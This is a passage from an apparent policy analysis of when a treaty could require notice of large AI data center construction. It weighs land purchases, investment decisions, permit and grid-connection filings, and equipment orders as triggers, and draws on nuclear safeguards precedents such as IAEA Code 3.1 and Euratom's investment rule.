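North Dakota senators voted 32 to 15 against a ban on data center nondisclosure agreements (Beach, 2026, *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote*). Developers would have had to declare under penalty of perjury that they had signed no such agreement, and could have lost their permits for a violation. An industry representative objected that the state could halt a project "over a paperwork violation" (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). Companies would probably raise the same objection to penalties for a late treaty notification.

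A treaty would need national laws that prevent NDAs and other private contracts from excusing a developer, seller or local official from reporting to the authority that sends the notifications. It would not need a general ban on NDAs.

### Sites without a new land deal

A company that already owns its site would never trigger the rule, however large a data center it built there. Drafters could make the duty to notify begin when the company both controls the land and intends to build a covered facility. But county records don't show intent, so the trigger would lose its main advantage, which is that those records can confirm it.

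A rule based on land deals could also miss expansions. In January 2026 Microsoft announced 15 more data centers, worth $13 billion, for a $7 billion complex under construction in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, according to Wisconsin Watch. If Microsoft already held the land, the rule would have covered the original complex but missed the expansion, which is almost two thirds of the total investment.

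A converted factory is easier to cover if the company has to buy or rent the building. A purchase-or-lease rule would then apply to a project that a groundbreaking rule could miss, though perhaps only 122 days before operation. It would not apply to a manufacturer that converts its own plant.

When a site has tenants, it is unclear whose deal should trigger notification. At Abilene, a rule covering only the first landholder would have applied to Lancium before anyone had announced an AI project, while a rule covering every lease could require several notifications for one building. Crusoe's lease fits best, because Crusoe constructs the buildings. But an AI company can also rent finished server halls, or rent only the computing inside them, which gives it no rights over the land. Epoch AI notes that such arrangements with cloud companies are sometimes secret, according to 404 Media's *Researchers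 Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Developers may build on state-owned land without buying it. This matters most in China, where the state owns urban land and collectives own most rural land. Chinese developers acquire the right to use land for a fixed term, so a definition limited to purchases would miss nearly every site in the country. Drafters could treat a grant of land-use rights as a lease. A ministry that builds on its own military base is harder to cover. The nearest equivalent to a deed would be the order assigning the site. The government could keep that order secret or change its date, and no private seller would have a copy.

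### Land prices and rivals

Companies object that early disclosure would raise the price of land. A developer often needs several neighboring parcels, and once the owners learn that a wealthy company is buying, the last to sell can hold out for far more. Prices are already high. One family at Port Washington sold 173 acres for $10.2 million, although the land's fair market value was $590,000, according to Space Daily. In Virginia, a data center company paid $66 million for 71 acres, or more than $935,000 an acre, according to *Blue Owl Buys 71 Acres in Virginia to Build Another Data Center* (Cornfield, 2026).

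The developer of a very large site could probably afford the increase. Even at the Virginia price, the land for the 800-acre Abilene campus would cost about $750 million. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, Abilene's planned 824 megawatts of computing would cost about $36 billion, so the land would add roughly two percent. Much of the money the developer lost would also go to the sellers. *The Residents Forced to Choose Amid Ohio's Tech Boom* (Cleland and Dutta, 2026) describes landowners who have to decide whether to sell without enough information to know if the offer is good.

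The concern about rivals is harder to dismiss. Speaking from a company's point of view, Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition told Wisconsin Watch, "I don't want my competition to know where I'm going." A competitor that learned of a site early could bid for nearby land or ask the same utility for power.

Confidential notice would largely answer both objections. The developer would tell its government, which would tell the treaty body, and neither would publish the location or the buyer's name. Florida's 12-month exemption works somewhat like this at the state level. Some companies may need secrecy for less time. The data center company Applied Digital told North Dakota legislators that its NDA lasted about six weeks while it worked out whether a project was viable, and ended as permitting began.

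Confidentiality has drawbacks for the agreement, however. Other states can't question or object to a project that only the treaty body knows about. If they can see the notice, a government might pass the information to its own companies, and the developer would struggle to prove it. Leaks are likely in any case. The press, for example, linked Meta to Beaver Dam eight months before the company confirmed it. Outside researchers who find an unexplained site also couldn't check it against a secret list, so governments and the treaty body would have to find missing notifications themselves.

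## The decision to build

A company can own land for years without committing to build on it. That commitment usually comes with the final investment decision, when its board or backers formally approve the money. The term is common in the energy industry. The owner of a planned gas terminal, for example, finishes the design, signs up customers, arranges loans and then holds one vote, after which contractors start work. Stopping later would be very expensive, so a project that has passed this point should be much more likely to be finished than one whose owner has only bought land. There appear to be no statistics on this for AI data centers.

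### Why a data center may have several decisions, or none

Even a project with a single owner has more than one possible date for the decision to build. The board approves a budget, lenders sign loan agreements, and at financial close the borrower meets the lenders' last conditions and can draw the money. These steps can be months apart. At Abilene, land clearing began 16 months before the first building was in full operation, and Crusoe announced its financing 11 months before. With one month for filing and six for a response, dating the decision to the land clearing would have given nine months of useful warning, while dating it to the financing announcement would have given four.

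Companies also approve large campuses in phases. Crusoe's first phase at Abilene was 200 megawatts, so its approval would not have required notice under a 500-megawatt threshold. A developer could avoid giving notice by approving one building at a time, each below the threshold. Drafters could add together all the approvals at one site, but the early buildings would still go up without notice if the developer had not yet decided to build the rest. Counting planned expansions as well would cover those buildings, but it would also produce more notices for expansions that are never built, like the one OpenAI abandoned at Abilene.

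The developer and the tenant decide separately, and each may wait for the other. Lenders usually want a signed lease before they fund a building, while a tenant wants to know that the developer can pay for it. The tenant often buys the computing hardware, so the biggest decision may be the tenant's. A rule tied to the developer's decision could require notification before anyone has chosen to put AI chips in the building, while a rule tied to the tenant's decision might not require it until the building is partly built.

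A large technology company that pays for data centers with its own cash might never make a separate decision on each project. Its board can approve a yearly budget for dozens of sites and leave executives to divide the money.

In a state project, the only decision may be an internal order. Iran's account of its uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, a tunnel site near the city of Qom, is an example. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran wrote that its atomic energy organization had asked another state body for one of several protected sites and received Fordow in the second half of 2007.

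### Code 3.1 of the nuclear safeguards system

The best-tested rule triggered by a decision to build comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. States under full safeguards must give the agency design information, which describes a facility's purpose, layout and capacity and how material will move through it. Iran's safeguards agreement requires this information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility". Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a supplementary document, sets the actual deadline.

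The original version of Code 3.1 required design information "normally not later than 180 days" before a facility was due to receive its first nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The modified version requires preliminary information "as soon as the decision to construct or to authorise construction has been taken", whichever comes first, according to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009).

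The change followed the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear program. A British government answer in Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament, presents the proposal for earlier design information as part of the response to Iraq. The IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) gives the main aim of the reforms as detecting activities that states should have declared. But under the original wording, a state could build a whole plant in secret and owe no design information until about six months before nuclear material arrived, so finding the construction site would not have revealed a breach. The 2011 finding against Syria relied on the modified wording. Under the original, a state might not yet have had to declare a reactor that had not received fuel.

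The IAEA also had practical reasons for wanting early notice. In its 2009 report on Iran, it noted that late information leaves it less time to plan safeguards and less confidence that a state has no other facilities under construction. The IAEA's *Enhancing National Safeguards Infrastructure to Support the Introduction of Nuclear Power* says the agency needs to estimate its inspection workload three to five years ahead. It also recommends planning cameras, seals and data cables at the design stage, because fitting them later costs more. The same would probably apply to monitoring equipment in server halls.

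The IAEA's board endorsed the change in February 1992, along with two fixed deadlines for more detailed information. The table applies all three deadlines to Abilene, treating the first deliveries of chip racks in June 2025 as the equivalent of the first nuclear material.

| What the state submits | Nuclear deadline | Equivalent date at Abilene | Months before first operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design information | When somebody decides to build or authorizes construction | May 31, 2024, at the latest | 16 or more |
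| Full questionnaire, from construction plans | 180 days before construction starts | December 3, 2023 | 22 |
| Full questionnaire, for the facility as built | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | About December 2024 | 9 |

The original Code 3.1 would therefore have given about nine months' warning at Abilene, and the modified version at least seven months more. The middle deadline is harder to apply to data centers. Crusoe may not have settled its plans by December 2023, and if so, it would have had to wait 180 days after submitting the questionnaire before clearing land. Six months is a short delay for a nuclear plant, which the IAEA allows seven to ten years to contract and build. But it is more than a quarter of the time the largest AI sites take to go from empty land to operation, and developers would probably resist it strongly.

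Preliminary design information is much less of a burden to provide. The IAEA guidance lists details of the plant's owner, operator, purpose and location, the reactor's type and power, and a provisional timetable. An AI developer should know most of the equivalent details for a data center when it commits the money, though perhaps not who will use the chips. The guidance also advises regulators to set these deadlines separately from licensing, since the operator may not yet have applied for a license.

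Above all, a treaty should require states to declare a data center's location. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, the day before Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. A year later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was. In November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" that it had not been able to inspect the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

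Moving the trigger earlier was slow because each state had to agree to change its Subsidiary Arrangements. Iran accepted the modified version only in 2003. In 2009, according to the IAEA legal adviser, more than 60 states with little or no nuclear material still had agreements based on the older text.

Iran stopped applying the modified version in 2007 and again in 2021. It is now the only state with a full safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply it. Iran told the IAEA in 2024 that the modified version was suspended, and the agency replied that Iran could not suspend it alone, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). They disagree about which version binds Iran, so agreeing on the date of every decision would not settle the dispute.

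The legal adviser found Iran's conduct inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. But he considered it difficult to call the use of the older version a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agreement was broadly worded and the agency had accepted the older deadline for some 22 years. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by putting the trigger in its main text, or by stating that a breach of the annex is a breach of the agreement. The first option would make the trigger harder to update as construction methods change.

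British drafters have copied the wording about decisions, although a European nuclear rule counts back from supplier contracts. The UK government's draft *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) would require an operator that changes a facility's purpose, type or capacity to declare preliminary design information "as soon as the decision to make the change has been taken". A similar clause for data centers would cover a factory conversion like xAI's, or a campus that switches from Bitcoin mining to AI. The draft also sets deadlines of 200 days where the IAEA uses 180, which presumably gives the British regulator time to check the information and pass it on. A treaty that relies on national authorities to collect notifications would need a similar margin.

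### The Commerce Department's six-month window

The United States came close to adopting a rule on planned AI computing. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on powerful AI models and large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) says the rule was meant to gather information about the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems.

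The text in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a company to notify the bureau if it was doing either of two things or planned to do so within six months. One was to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The other was to acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster that met two conditions:

- its machines were connected by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second;
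- its theoretical maximum for AI training exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision.

Notifications were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. The April notification, for example, had to include everything planned up to October 15. The bureau would then send questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

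On each notification date, the company has to say what it intends to do in the next six months, so the proposal does not depend on when the company formed its plan. The answer is either true or false, and later events can help to test it. If a company leaves a cluster out of its April notification and takes delivery in August, investigators can ask when it ordered the chips and the power equipment. Anything with a lead time of more than four months must have been on order by then.

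The warning is short, however. A company planning to acquire a cluster on October 14 would have to report it on April 15, six months ahead, but one planning to acquire it on October 16 could wait until July 15, three months ahead. A company that formed its plan just after one reporting date and acquired the cluster before the next would give no advance notice. At Abilene, if Oracle's first deliveries in June 2025 counted as acquiring the cluster, the notification would have been due on January 15, about eight months before Building 1 was in full operation. If other states needed six months to respond, they would have had about two months to spare.

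The proposal also did not define "developing" a cluster, which might begin with the first delivery of chips or with the construction of the building. It did not define what it meant to "plan" an acquisition either, so a company whose board had not yet voted might have claimed that it had only considered one. A treaty could deal with both problems by listing signs of a plan, such as a signed lease for a building that does not yet exist, and by counting back from the start of construction instead of the arrival of chips.

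President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still a proposal at the last stage on record before that, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The proposal also cited the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry, but the instruction to collect these reports came from the order. No company therefore seems to have filed a quarterly notification, and there is no evidence of how well the six-month window would have worked.

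### What merger law does about unfinished deals

American merger law also deals with companies whose plans are not yet final. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait, usually 30 days, before they complete the deal. The parties choose when to file and don't have to do so on the day they decide to merge, but the ban on closing early gives them a reason to file in time.

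The law restricts how early the parties to a deal can file. They need at least a signed letter of intent or agreement in principle, with a sworn statement that they intend in good faith to complete the deal. A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in February 2025 added that if the letter lacked detail, the parties also had to submit a document, such as a term sheet or draft agreement, detailed enough to show that the deal was more than hypothetical. A federal court in Texas vacated that rule in February 2026, which appears to leave only the older requirements.

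Data center notifications could also require a minimum level of detail. Having to identify the land, planned capacity, power source and funding source for each site could stop a state from flooding the treaty body with speculative ones. Merger clearance also lapses if the parties have not closed the deal within a year. A data center notification could likewise lapse unless the developer renewed it, which would remove abandoned projects from the list.

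The comparison with mergers is weaker on enforcement. Companies can hardly merge in secret, because they need courts, banks and shareholders to recognize the result. A government that builds a data center on its own land doesn't need that recognition.

### What could date a decision

Board minutes are unreliable proof of when a company decided to build. They record the vote and its date, but the company writes them and chooses what to put to a vote. Its board could approve a "preparation budget" large enough to clear the land and order transformers, then hold the formal vote months later without delaying the opening.

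Drafters could reduce the problem by treating a company as having decided to build once its binding commitments reach, say, five percent of the project's expected cost. For a gigawatt of server power, that would be about $2.2 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost. Land alone would rarely cost that much, but the contracts for buildings and power equipment probably would. An auditor with access to the accounts could check when commitments reached that level, but other states could not check from outside. The developer might also understate the expected cost or spread contracts among several companies.

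Financing documents are better evidence, because lenders and their lawyers would risk a great deal by changing a date. In the United States, construction lenders also normally register a mortgage in the county records, which outsiders can read. But loans can come late, as they may have at Abilene, and a company that builds with its own cash may not sign a project loan.

Public announcements are the easiest to check, and a state can hardly deny a decision that its own officials have announced. The IAEA has used such announcements against Iran. Iranian officials said publicly that the government had decided to build a power plant at Darkhovin, and the agency's legal adviser took those statements to show that design information was due. Iran supplied it in September 2009, 21 months after the agency first asked. The agency has since cited a 2023 notice on an Iranian government website that Iran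 had chosen locations for new reactors.

However, an announcement shows at most that the developer had decided to build by that day, and some announcements come before any real commitment. Developers may publicize a campus to attract tenants or investors before they have the money. Others wait until work is under way, as Crusoe did when it announced its first phase at Abilene seven weeks after land clearing began, and a secret project would have no announcement at all.

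Fordow shows how hard it is to date a decision without such records. Iran said that construction began in the second half of 2007. Satellite images showed work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the IAEA that design work had started in 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS 2009) used images to place the start of construction on the enrichment plant itself between January 2006 and June 2007, a range of about 17 months. Its analysts thought the older tunnels probably had another purpose at first. *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that Iranian officials also said the site was not originally meant for enrichment, and cited as proof that they had changed the number of centrifuges to fit the space. A developer that moves AI chips into an existing warehouse could likewise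 say, perhaps truthfully, that the building was not originally meant for AI.

The IAEA asked to see the original design documents and to interview the project manager and the designers. Nobody had established when Iran decided to build, but the declaration in September 2009 still violated the modified Code 3.1, because it was about two years late even by Iran's own date. Under the original Code 3.1 it would have been early, because Iran planned to start the plant in 2011. Uncertainty about the decision date would matter more for a data center, where a disputed range of 17 months could cover most of the construction.

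The agency also asked Iran to confirm that it had neither decided to build nor authorized any other undeclared nuclear facility, and a board resolution from the IAEA (2009) repeated the request. The Commerce Department's proposal would have made such statements routine. After reporting a planned cluster or training run, a company with nothing new to report would have had to say so in each of the next seven quarters. A treaty could require the same of every state able to build a covered data center. If an undeclared site were later discovered, investigators would need to show only that the decision to build it came before the state's latest statement denying any such decision, and the lead times of the equipment there might be enough to prove that.

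## Filing for permits and for a grid connection

A company can change the date on its own board minutes more easily than on a permit application, because the office that receives the application records the date and keeps a copy. Before a large data center opens, its developer normally files several such documents with a city or county, a state environmental agency and the local utility.

### What the filings contain

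The table shows what outsiders could usually learn from each American filing if they had a copy.

| Filing | Location | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site plan | The parcel and the position of each building | Number of buildings and floor area | Sometimes the order of phases |
| Building permit | The address of one building | Floor area, often construction cost | Work on that building is probably near |
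| Air-quality permit | Where the generators or turbines will stand | Number of machines and capacity of each | Little beyond the date of the application |
| Water permit or supply request | The site and the water source | Expected demand, a rough guide to cooling | Sometimes the date supply should begin |
| Request for grid power | The site | Megawatts | The date power is needed and how fast demand will grow |

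Developers rarely have to report AI chips on these forms, but the power they request is a direct measure of size. Under the *Data Center Tariff* of AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, a developer that wants 25 megawatts or more must give a specific location, the final demand and the schedule on which demand will rise.

Air permits are less direct evidence, but outsiders can get copies more easily. Data centers normally need them because backup diesel generators pollute when they run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications for gas turbines or generators often also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings.

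Developers often install enough backup generators to carry the whole site at peak demand, so adding up their capacity gives an estimate of total power. Suppose a permit lists 200 generators of 3 megawatts each. If they can carry the full load, the facility draws about 600 megawatts, of which roughly 460 goes to computing. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites. If the same generators covered only half the load, the facility would draw 1,200 megawatts. A treaty body that relied on backup capacity could wrongly conclude that a very large site was below the threshold.

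Cooling equipment can be used as a cross-check. A permit document for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, lists the capacity of its cooling towers as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The standard conversion is about 4.4 kilowatts of heat for every 3 gallons per minute, so this is about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI had estimated 210.5 megawatts from the size and number of the fans in an aerial image.

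Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable sources on future plans, but a project's schedule and size can change after the permits are filed. Microsoft, for instance, paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. A notification copied from a filing would also go out of date, so a treaty should probably require an update when planned capacity or the opening date changes by more than a set amount.

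### The case for a filing as the trigger

The developer has to prepare these documents anyway, so notifying could mean little more than sending a copy to the authority that handles treaty notifications. The government could also tell its permit offices to forward applications to that authority, which would help if a developer forgot the duty or claimed not to know about it.

Developers also have a strong reason to file, since they can't legally open without the approvals. They have less reason to answer a separate questionnaire. Texas agencies surveyed data center operators about water and electricity in 2026 and heard back from only 28 companies, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Governor Greg Abbott cited the poor response in a letter ordering regulators to deny a grid connection to any project that did not comply with a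 new audit (Abbott, 2026). A treaty duty to notify would have similar force if approval were conditional on notification.

The amount of warning depends heavily on which filing the rule names. AEP Ohio (2025) told developers who had requested power studies by September 8, 2025, that the grid could not reliably supply any of them until about the last quarter of 2031. For a site that waits for the grid, notice on the day of the request would give roughly six years' warning. At Abilene, by contrast, Crusoe applied for its air permit for on-site generation only eight months before the first building was fully operating. Allowing one month for filing and six for a response would have left only one month of useful warning.

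A rule that referred only to "the first permit application" would therefore be too vague. A request to build a driveway might trigger the duty to notify, or a developer might argue that only the last major permit counted.

### Power requests that lead nowhere

Most of the power that developers request may never reach a data center. In the summer of 2025, 50 customers had expressed interest in a total of 30 gigawatts from AEP Ohio, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. The utility then asked for proof of site control and a study fee, and requests fell to 13 gigawatts. By February 2026, developers had signed contracts for only 5.6 gigawatts, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had about 474 gigawatts of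 requests in August 2026, about 90 percent of them from data centers. An April breakdown in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* shows that 321 of 445.8 gigawatts had no studies submitted and that only 5.9 gigawatts was already drawing power. ERCOT now requires large projects to post $50,000 per megawatt and prove site control to enter its first group study. At Oncor, a Texas utility, about 44 of the 298 gigawatts requested qualified, according to Utility Dive.

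These figures are not completion rates, because many Texas requests are recent and the queue runs to 2033. The Ohio starting figure of 30 gigawatts is also disputed. *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Evans, 2026) reports that Ryan Ausberger, president of the trade group OMA, called it a "speculative claim to the media" that AEP never used for planning. A slide from the parent company (AEP, 2025) put the queue higher, at 38 gigawatts. Some developers who dropped out may also have moved to another utility or decided to generate their own power.

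The Ohio numbers still allow a rough estimate of how much a later trigger reduces false alarms. If every signed contract became a covered AI data center, a rule triggered by the first inquiry would have produced about 4.3 megawatts of false alarms for each megawatt of real facilities, and a rule triggered by the paid study request about 1.3. The later trigger would still have left about six years before the grid could supply the power, so drafters would lose little by ignoring casual inquiries.

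### What deposits can filter out

AEP Ohio's study fee is at most $100,000, which is trivial for a project worth billions, so proof of site control may have discouraged more developers than the fee did. Signing a contract commits a customer to much more. A customer that cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, must reimburse the utility for everything it has built to serve the site. Customers must also guarantee half of the minimum charges for the full term, which can be 12 years, but AEP Ohio waives this requirement for companies with strong credit ratings and enough cash.

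The Texas deposit is $50 million for a gigawatt, or about a tenth of one percent of what a gigawatt of AI computing typically costs. That would stop a speculator who only has an option to buy a field, but a large technology company could afford deposits at several sites and build at only one. AEP's Texas utility addresses this more directly by asking developers to disclose overlapping requests. A treaty notification could include the same disclosure, and the treaty body could then group alternative sites as one project.

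ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes a further deadline, planned for June 2027, by which projects in the first Texas group must post security for their development and prove they have the site control needed to build. A developer might pass the first check and fail the second, so a treaty that copied this system would need to specify which check starts the duty to notify.

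Filters reduce the number of notifications, but a few huge projects can still dominate the total load. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that AEP's contracted large loads across its whole territory rose 22 percent to 84 gigawatts in October 2026, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio. That site is almost twice as large as all the Ohio contracts signed under the new rules by February combined.

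AEP Ohio also adds together new facilities at a single location, so a developer can't escape its rules by splitting a project into requests below 25 megawatts. A similar treaty provision should also cover separate companies with the same owner.

### Sites that never ask for grid power

A trigger based on grid requests would miss sites that generate all their own power, as two of the Stargate campuses may do. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, describes Project Matador, a private grid planned outside Amarillo, Texas. State regulators approved an air permit for 90 combustion turbines there, and a month later the developer applied to add another five gigawatts. The grid would total nearly 17 gigawatts, including nuclear, solar and batteries. None of these plants will appear on ERCOT's list of power projects seeking a connection.

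The air permit fills that gap, because gas turbines need one whether or not they connect to the grid, and an application for 90 turbines is unlikely to be for an office park's backup power. Drafters would therefore have to name applications for on-site generation as well as requests for grid power. They should also check for exemptions. According to *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance in July 2026 that the federal Acid Rain Program does not apply to power plants cut off from the public grid. The guidance does not remove the need for other air permits.

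### Building before the permit arrives

Existing federal rules bar developers from certain permanent work on a source of pollution, including laying its foundations and underground pipework, before they have an air permit, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). At a data center, the sources are the generators and turbines, because the halls that hold the chips emit nothing.

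In September 2025 the EPA issued guidance that lets developers start building parts of a data center before the air permit arrives. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* lists building foundations, structural steel and external walls among the allowed work. Developers still can't install the generators or turbines, their foundations or the related piping. In May 2026 the EPA proposed adding this interpretation to its regulations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Accelerating AI Infrastructure* (2026). The agency had planned to finish the rule by September but does not appear to have done so by early December, so the guidance remains in place.

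The federal guidance covers major sources of pollution. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, issued similar guidance in January for smaller sources, including the backup diesel generators that nearly all its data centers use, according to Truthout's *Trump’s EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers*.

A treaty rule triggered by the approval of an air permit could therefore take effect only after the walls were up. Using the application date would help, but a developer that doesn't need its generators until late might also apply late. Crusoe applied at Abilene about a month after the first shell was complete, and that was before the new guidance. Some developers may run generators without waiting for a permit, as xAI may have done with turbines in Memphis.

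Another EPA proposal, published in July 2026, would let states decide whether to require public notice and a 30-day comment period for certain smaller air permits. This could make it harder for the public to learn about planned AI data centers, according to PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026). *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 4,200 comments and was not final in early October. State agencies would still receive the applications and could pass them on under a treaty, but researchers and foreign governments would lose a way to check that the agencies had done so.

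### Closed records and exempt projects

Local governments differ in what they publish online, even within the United States. Epoch AI notes that the differences are greater worldwide, and that without permits it can't project a site's future as far ahead, especially before construction starts. Its database is mostly American and covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

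Grid requests are less public than air permits. AEP Ohio and ERCOT publish totals, from which an outsider can't tell when a particular company applied. Treaty inspectors would need the right to see individual requests.

That right would be less useful in a country where the government runs both the permit office and the utility, because the government could backdate a filing as easily as an order assigning state land. A private utility or an independent local authority makes backdating harder, since more people outside the central government would have to cooperate.

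A government can also excuse its own projects from filing. In the United States, local zoning rules generally don't bind the federal government when it builds on its own land. The Clean Air Act does apply to federal facilities, but the president can exempt one if the country's paramount interest requires it. A treaty could make such a project notifiable on the day a filing would have been due without the exemption. That would close the legal gap, but with no filing to check, other states would have to date the project from satellite images or other physical evidence.

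### State disclosure rules in 2026

American states have recently added their own reporting duties. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that by the end of July, legislatures had enacted or adopted 47 data center measures in their 2026 sessions, 12 of which involved collecting data or ordering a study. California, Texas and Pennsylvania have since acted, though not all by statute.

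California Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven bills on September 21 that require data center developers to disclose energy and water use, pay more for grid infrastructure and undergo environmental review, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Cities get more say in data center development under new California laws*. Developers must disclose water use before breaking ground, according to KALW's *Bills to regulate data farms approved before legislative session ends* (2026), so they could presumably wait until just before construction starts. A 2025 bill would have required data on water use earlier, before a developer applied for a building permit or business license. Newsom vetoed it, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

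Pennsylvania's rules come from the governor's August executive order, which bans non-disclosure agreements. *What Pennsylvania's data center rules mean for construction* (Obando, 2026) reports that lawyers said the rules could slow projects in early development. The order binds state agencies, so a developer would probably first encounter its requirements when approaching an agency for a permit. A later governor could revoke the order, as President Trump revoked the one behind the Commerce Department's reporting proposal.

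Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, set disclosure duties for sites that need 75 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The audit that Governor Abbott ordered in August 2026 applies before a project gets approval to connect to the grid. Developers must provide details of ownership, public subsidies, expected power and water use, cooling technology and on-site generation. ERCOT also wants purchase orders or delivery schedules for specialized machinery, and its staff will visit sites that are due to open soon.

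The audit's legal basis is weaker than the governor's letter suggests. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), state regulators conceded in August that they had no explicit authority over the "community impact" items and would rely on voluntary attestations. The firm lists ownership among those items, which a treaty body would particularly want to know. ERCOT hoped to file its reports by December 10, so it is too early to say how many developers answered fully.

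Texas regulators recommended that the next legislative session require data centers to register with the state's utility commission and the grid operator, ERCOT, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*. Registration would give Texas accurate information about the data centers' water and electricity operations. To be useful in a treaty, the requirement would have to apply when the developer requests power, because a register of working data centers would give other countries no advance warning.

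## Ordering equipment and chips

Developers order equipment with long delivery times, such as transformers and turbines, early, but a steel mill or a Bitcoin mine could use most of it too. AI chips have few other uses at that scale, but the developer or its tenant usually orders them later, and often for many sites at once. A rule triggered by "the first order" would have to specify whether it meant the first order of this equipment or of chips.

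### How early the orders go out

Requiring notice when a developer orders a large power transformer would usually give at least two years' warning, based on the lead times Lovely reports. The largest gas turbines can also take several years to arrive because few companies make them. Smaller models tend to arrive sooner, which helps explain their appeal to AI developers. A developer that finds a spare transformer, or takes over another buyer's place in the queue, can get its equipment much sooner.

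Chips generally take months rather than years to arrive, though the biggest buyers reserve supply well ahead. Chip makers don't publish comparable delivery times, and Oracle has not announced when it ordered the racks for Abilene.

The length of the warning also depends on which equipment orders trigger notification. Lancium's first substation at Abilene went up in 2022, so its transformers must have been on order at least 33 months before the campus first operated. Allowing one month for filing and six for a response, that order would have given at least 26 months of useful warning, but the warning would have been about a campus intended partly for Bitcoin mining. Crusoe's first known turbine order came only nine months before operation, which would have left two months.

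An order for chips is a much bigger commitment, because computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost. But chips are easy to resell or send elsewhere while demand is high. A large order therefore makes it very likely that somebody will run those chips, but it is a less reliable sign that a particular building will open.

### Euratom's three-month rule

The closest precedent is a European rule on nuclear investment, set out in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Article 41 requires companies in listed nuclear industries to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, about investment projects that meet criteria for type and size. Article 42 sets the deadline at three months before "the first contracts are concluded with the suppliers" or, if the company does the work with its own resources, three months before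 the work begins.

The treaty does not explain the second deadline, but without it the first would leave a gap. A company that made and installed its own equipment would never sign a supplier contract, so it would never have to give notice. Other companies might bring work in-house to avoid the rule.

Both deadlines count back from an event the company controls, whereas Code 3.1 requires notice once somebody has decided to build. Under the Euratom rule, a company must give notice at least three months before it signs or starts work, so the filing time *F* in the formula for useful warning, *T* − *F* − *R*, becomes minus three months. If land clearing at Abilene counted as the start of work, other states would have had 16 + 3 − 6 = 13 months of useful warning, compared with nine if Crusoe had been allowed a month to file afterwards.

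The rule also covers replacements and conversions above the size threshold, so a data center version could apply when an owner swaps ordinary servers for AI chips.

Companies report directly to the Commission and send their government a copy for information. If a company has its headquarters outside the Community, its local management may have to file. If companies reported to an AI treaty body in this way, the body would not depend on governments to pass on each notice. But the United States and China might well refuse to let their companies report directly to an international body.

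The Euratom rule had a different purpose, however. The same chapter of the treaty requires the Commission to publish production targets and investment needs so that companies can coordinate their plans. The rule is therefore little evidence of how well a supplier-contract trigger would work against a state that wanted to hide a facility.

### The form and the Commission's reply

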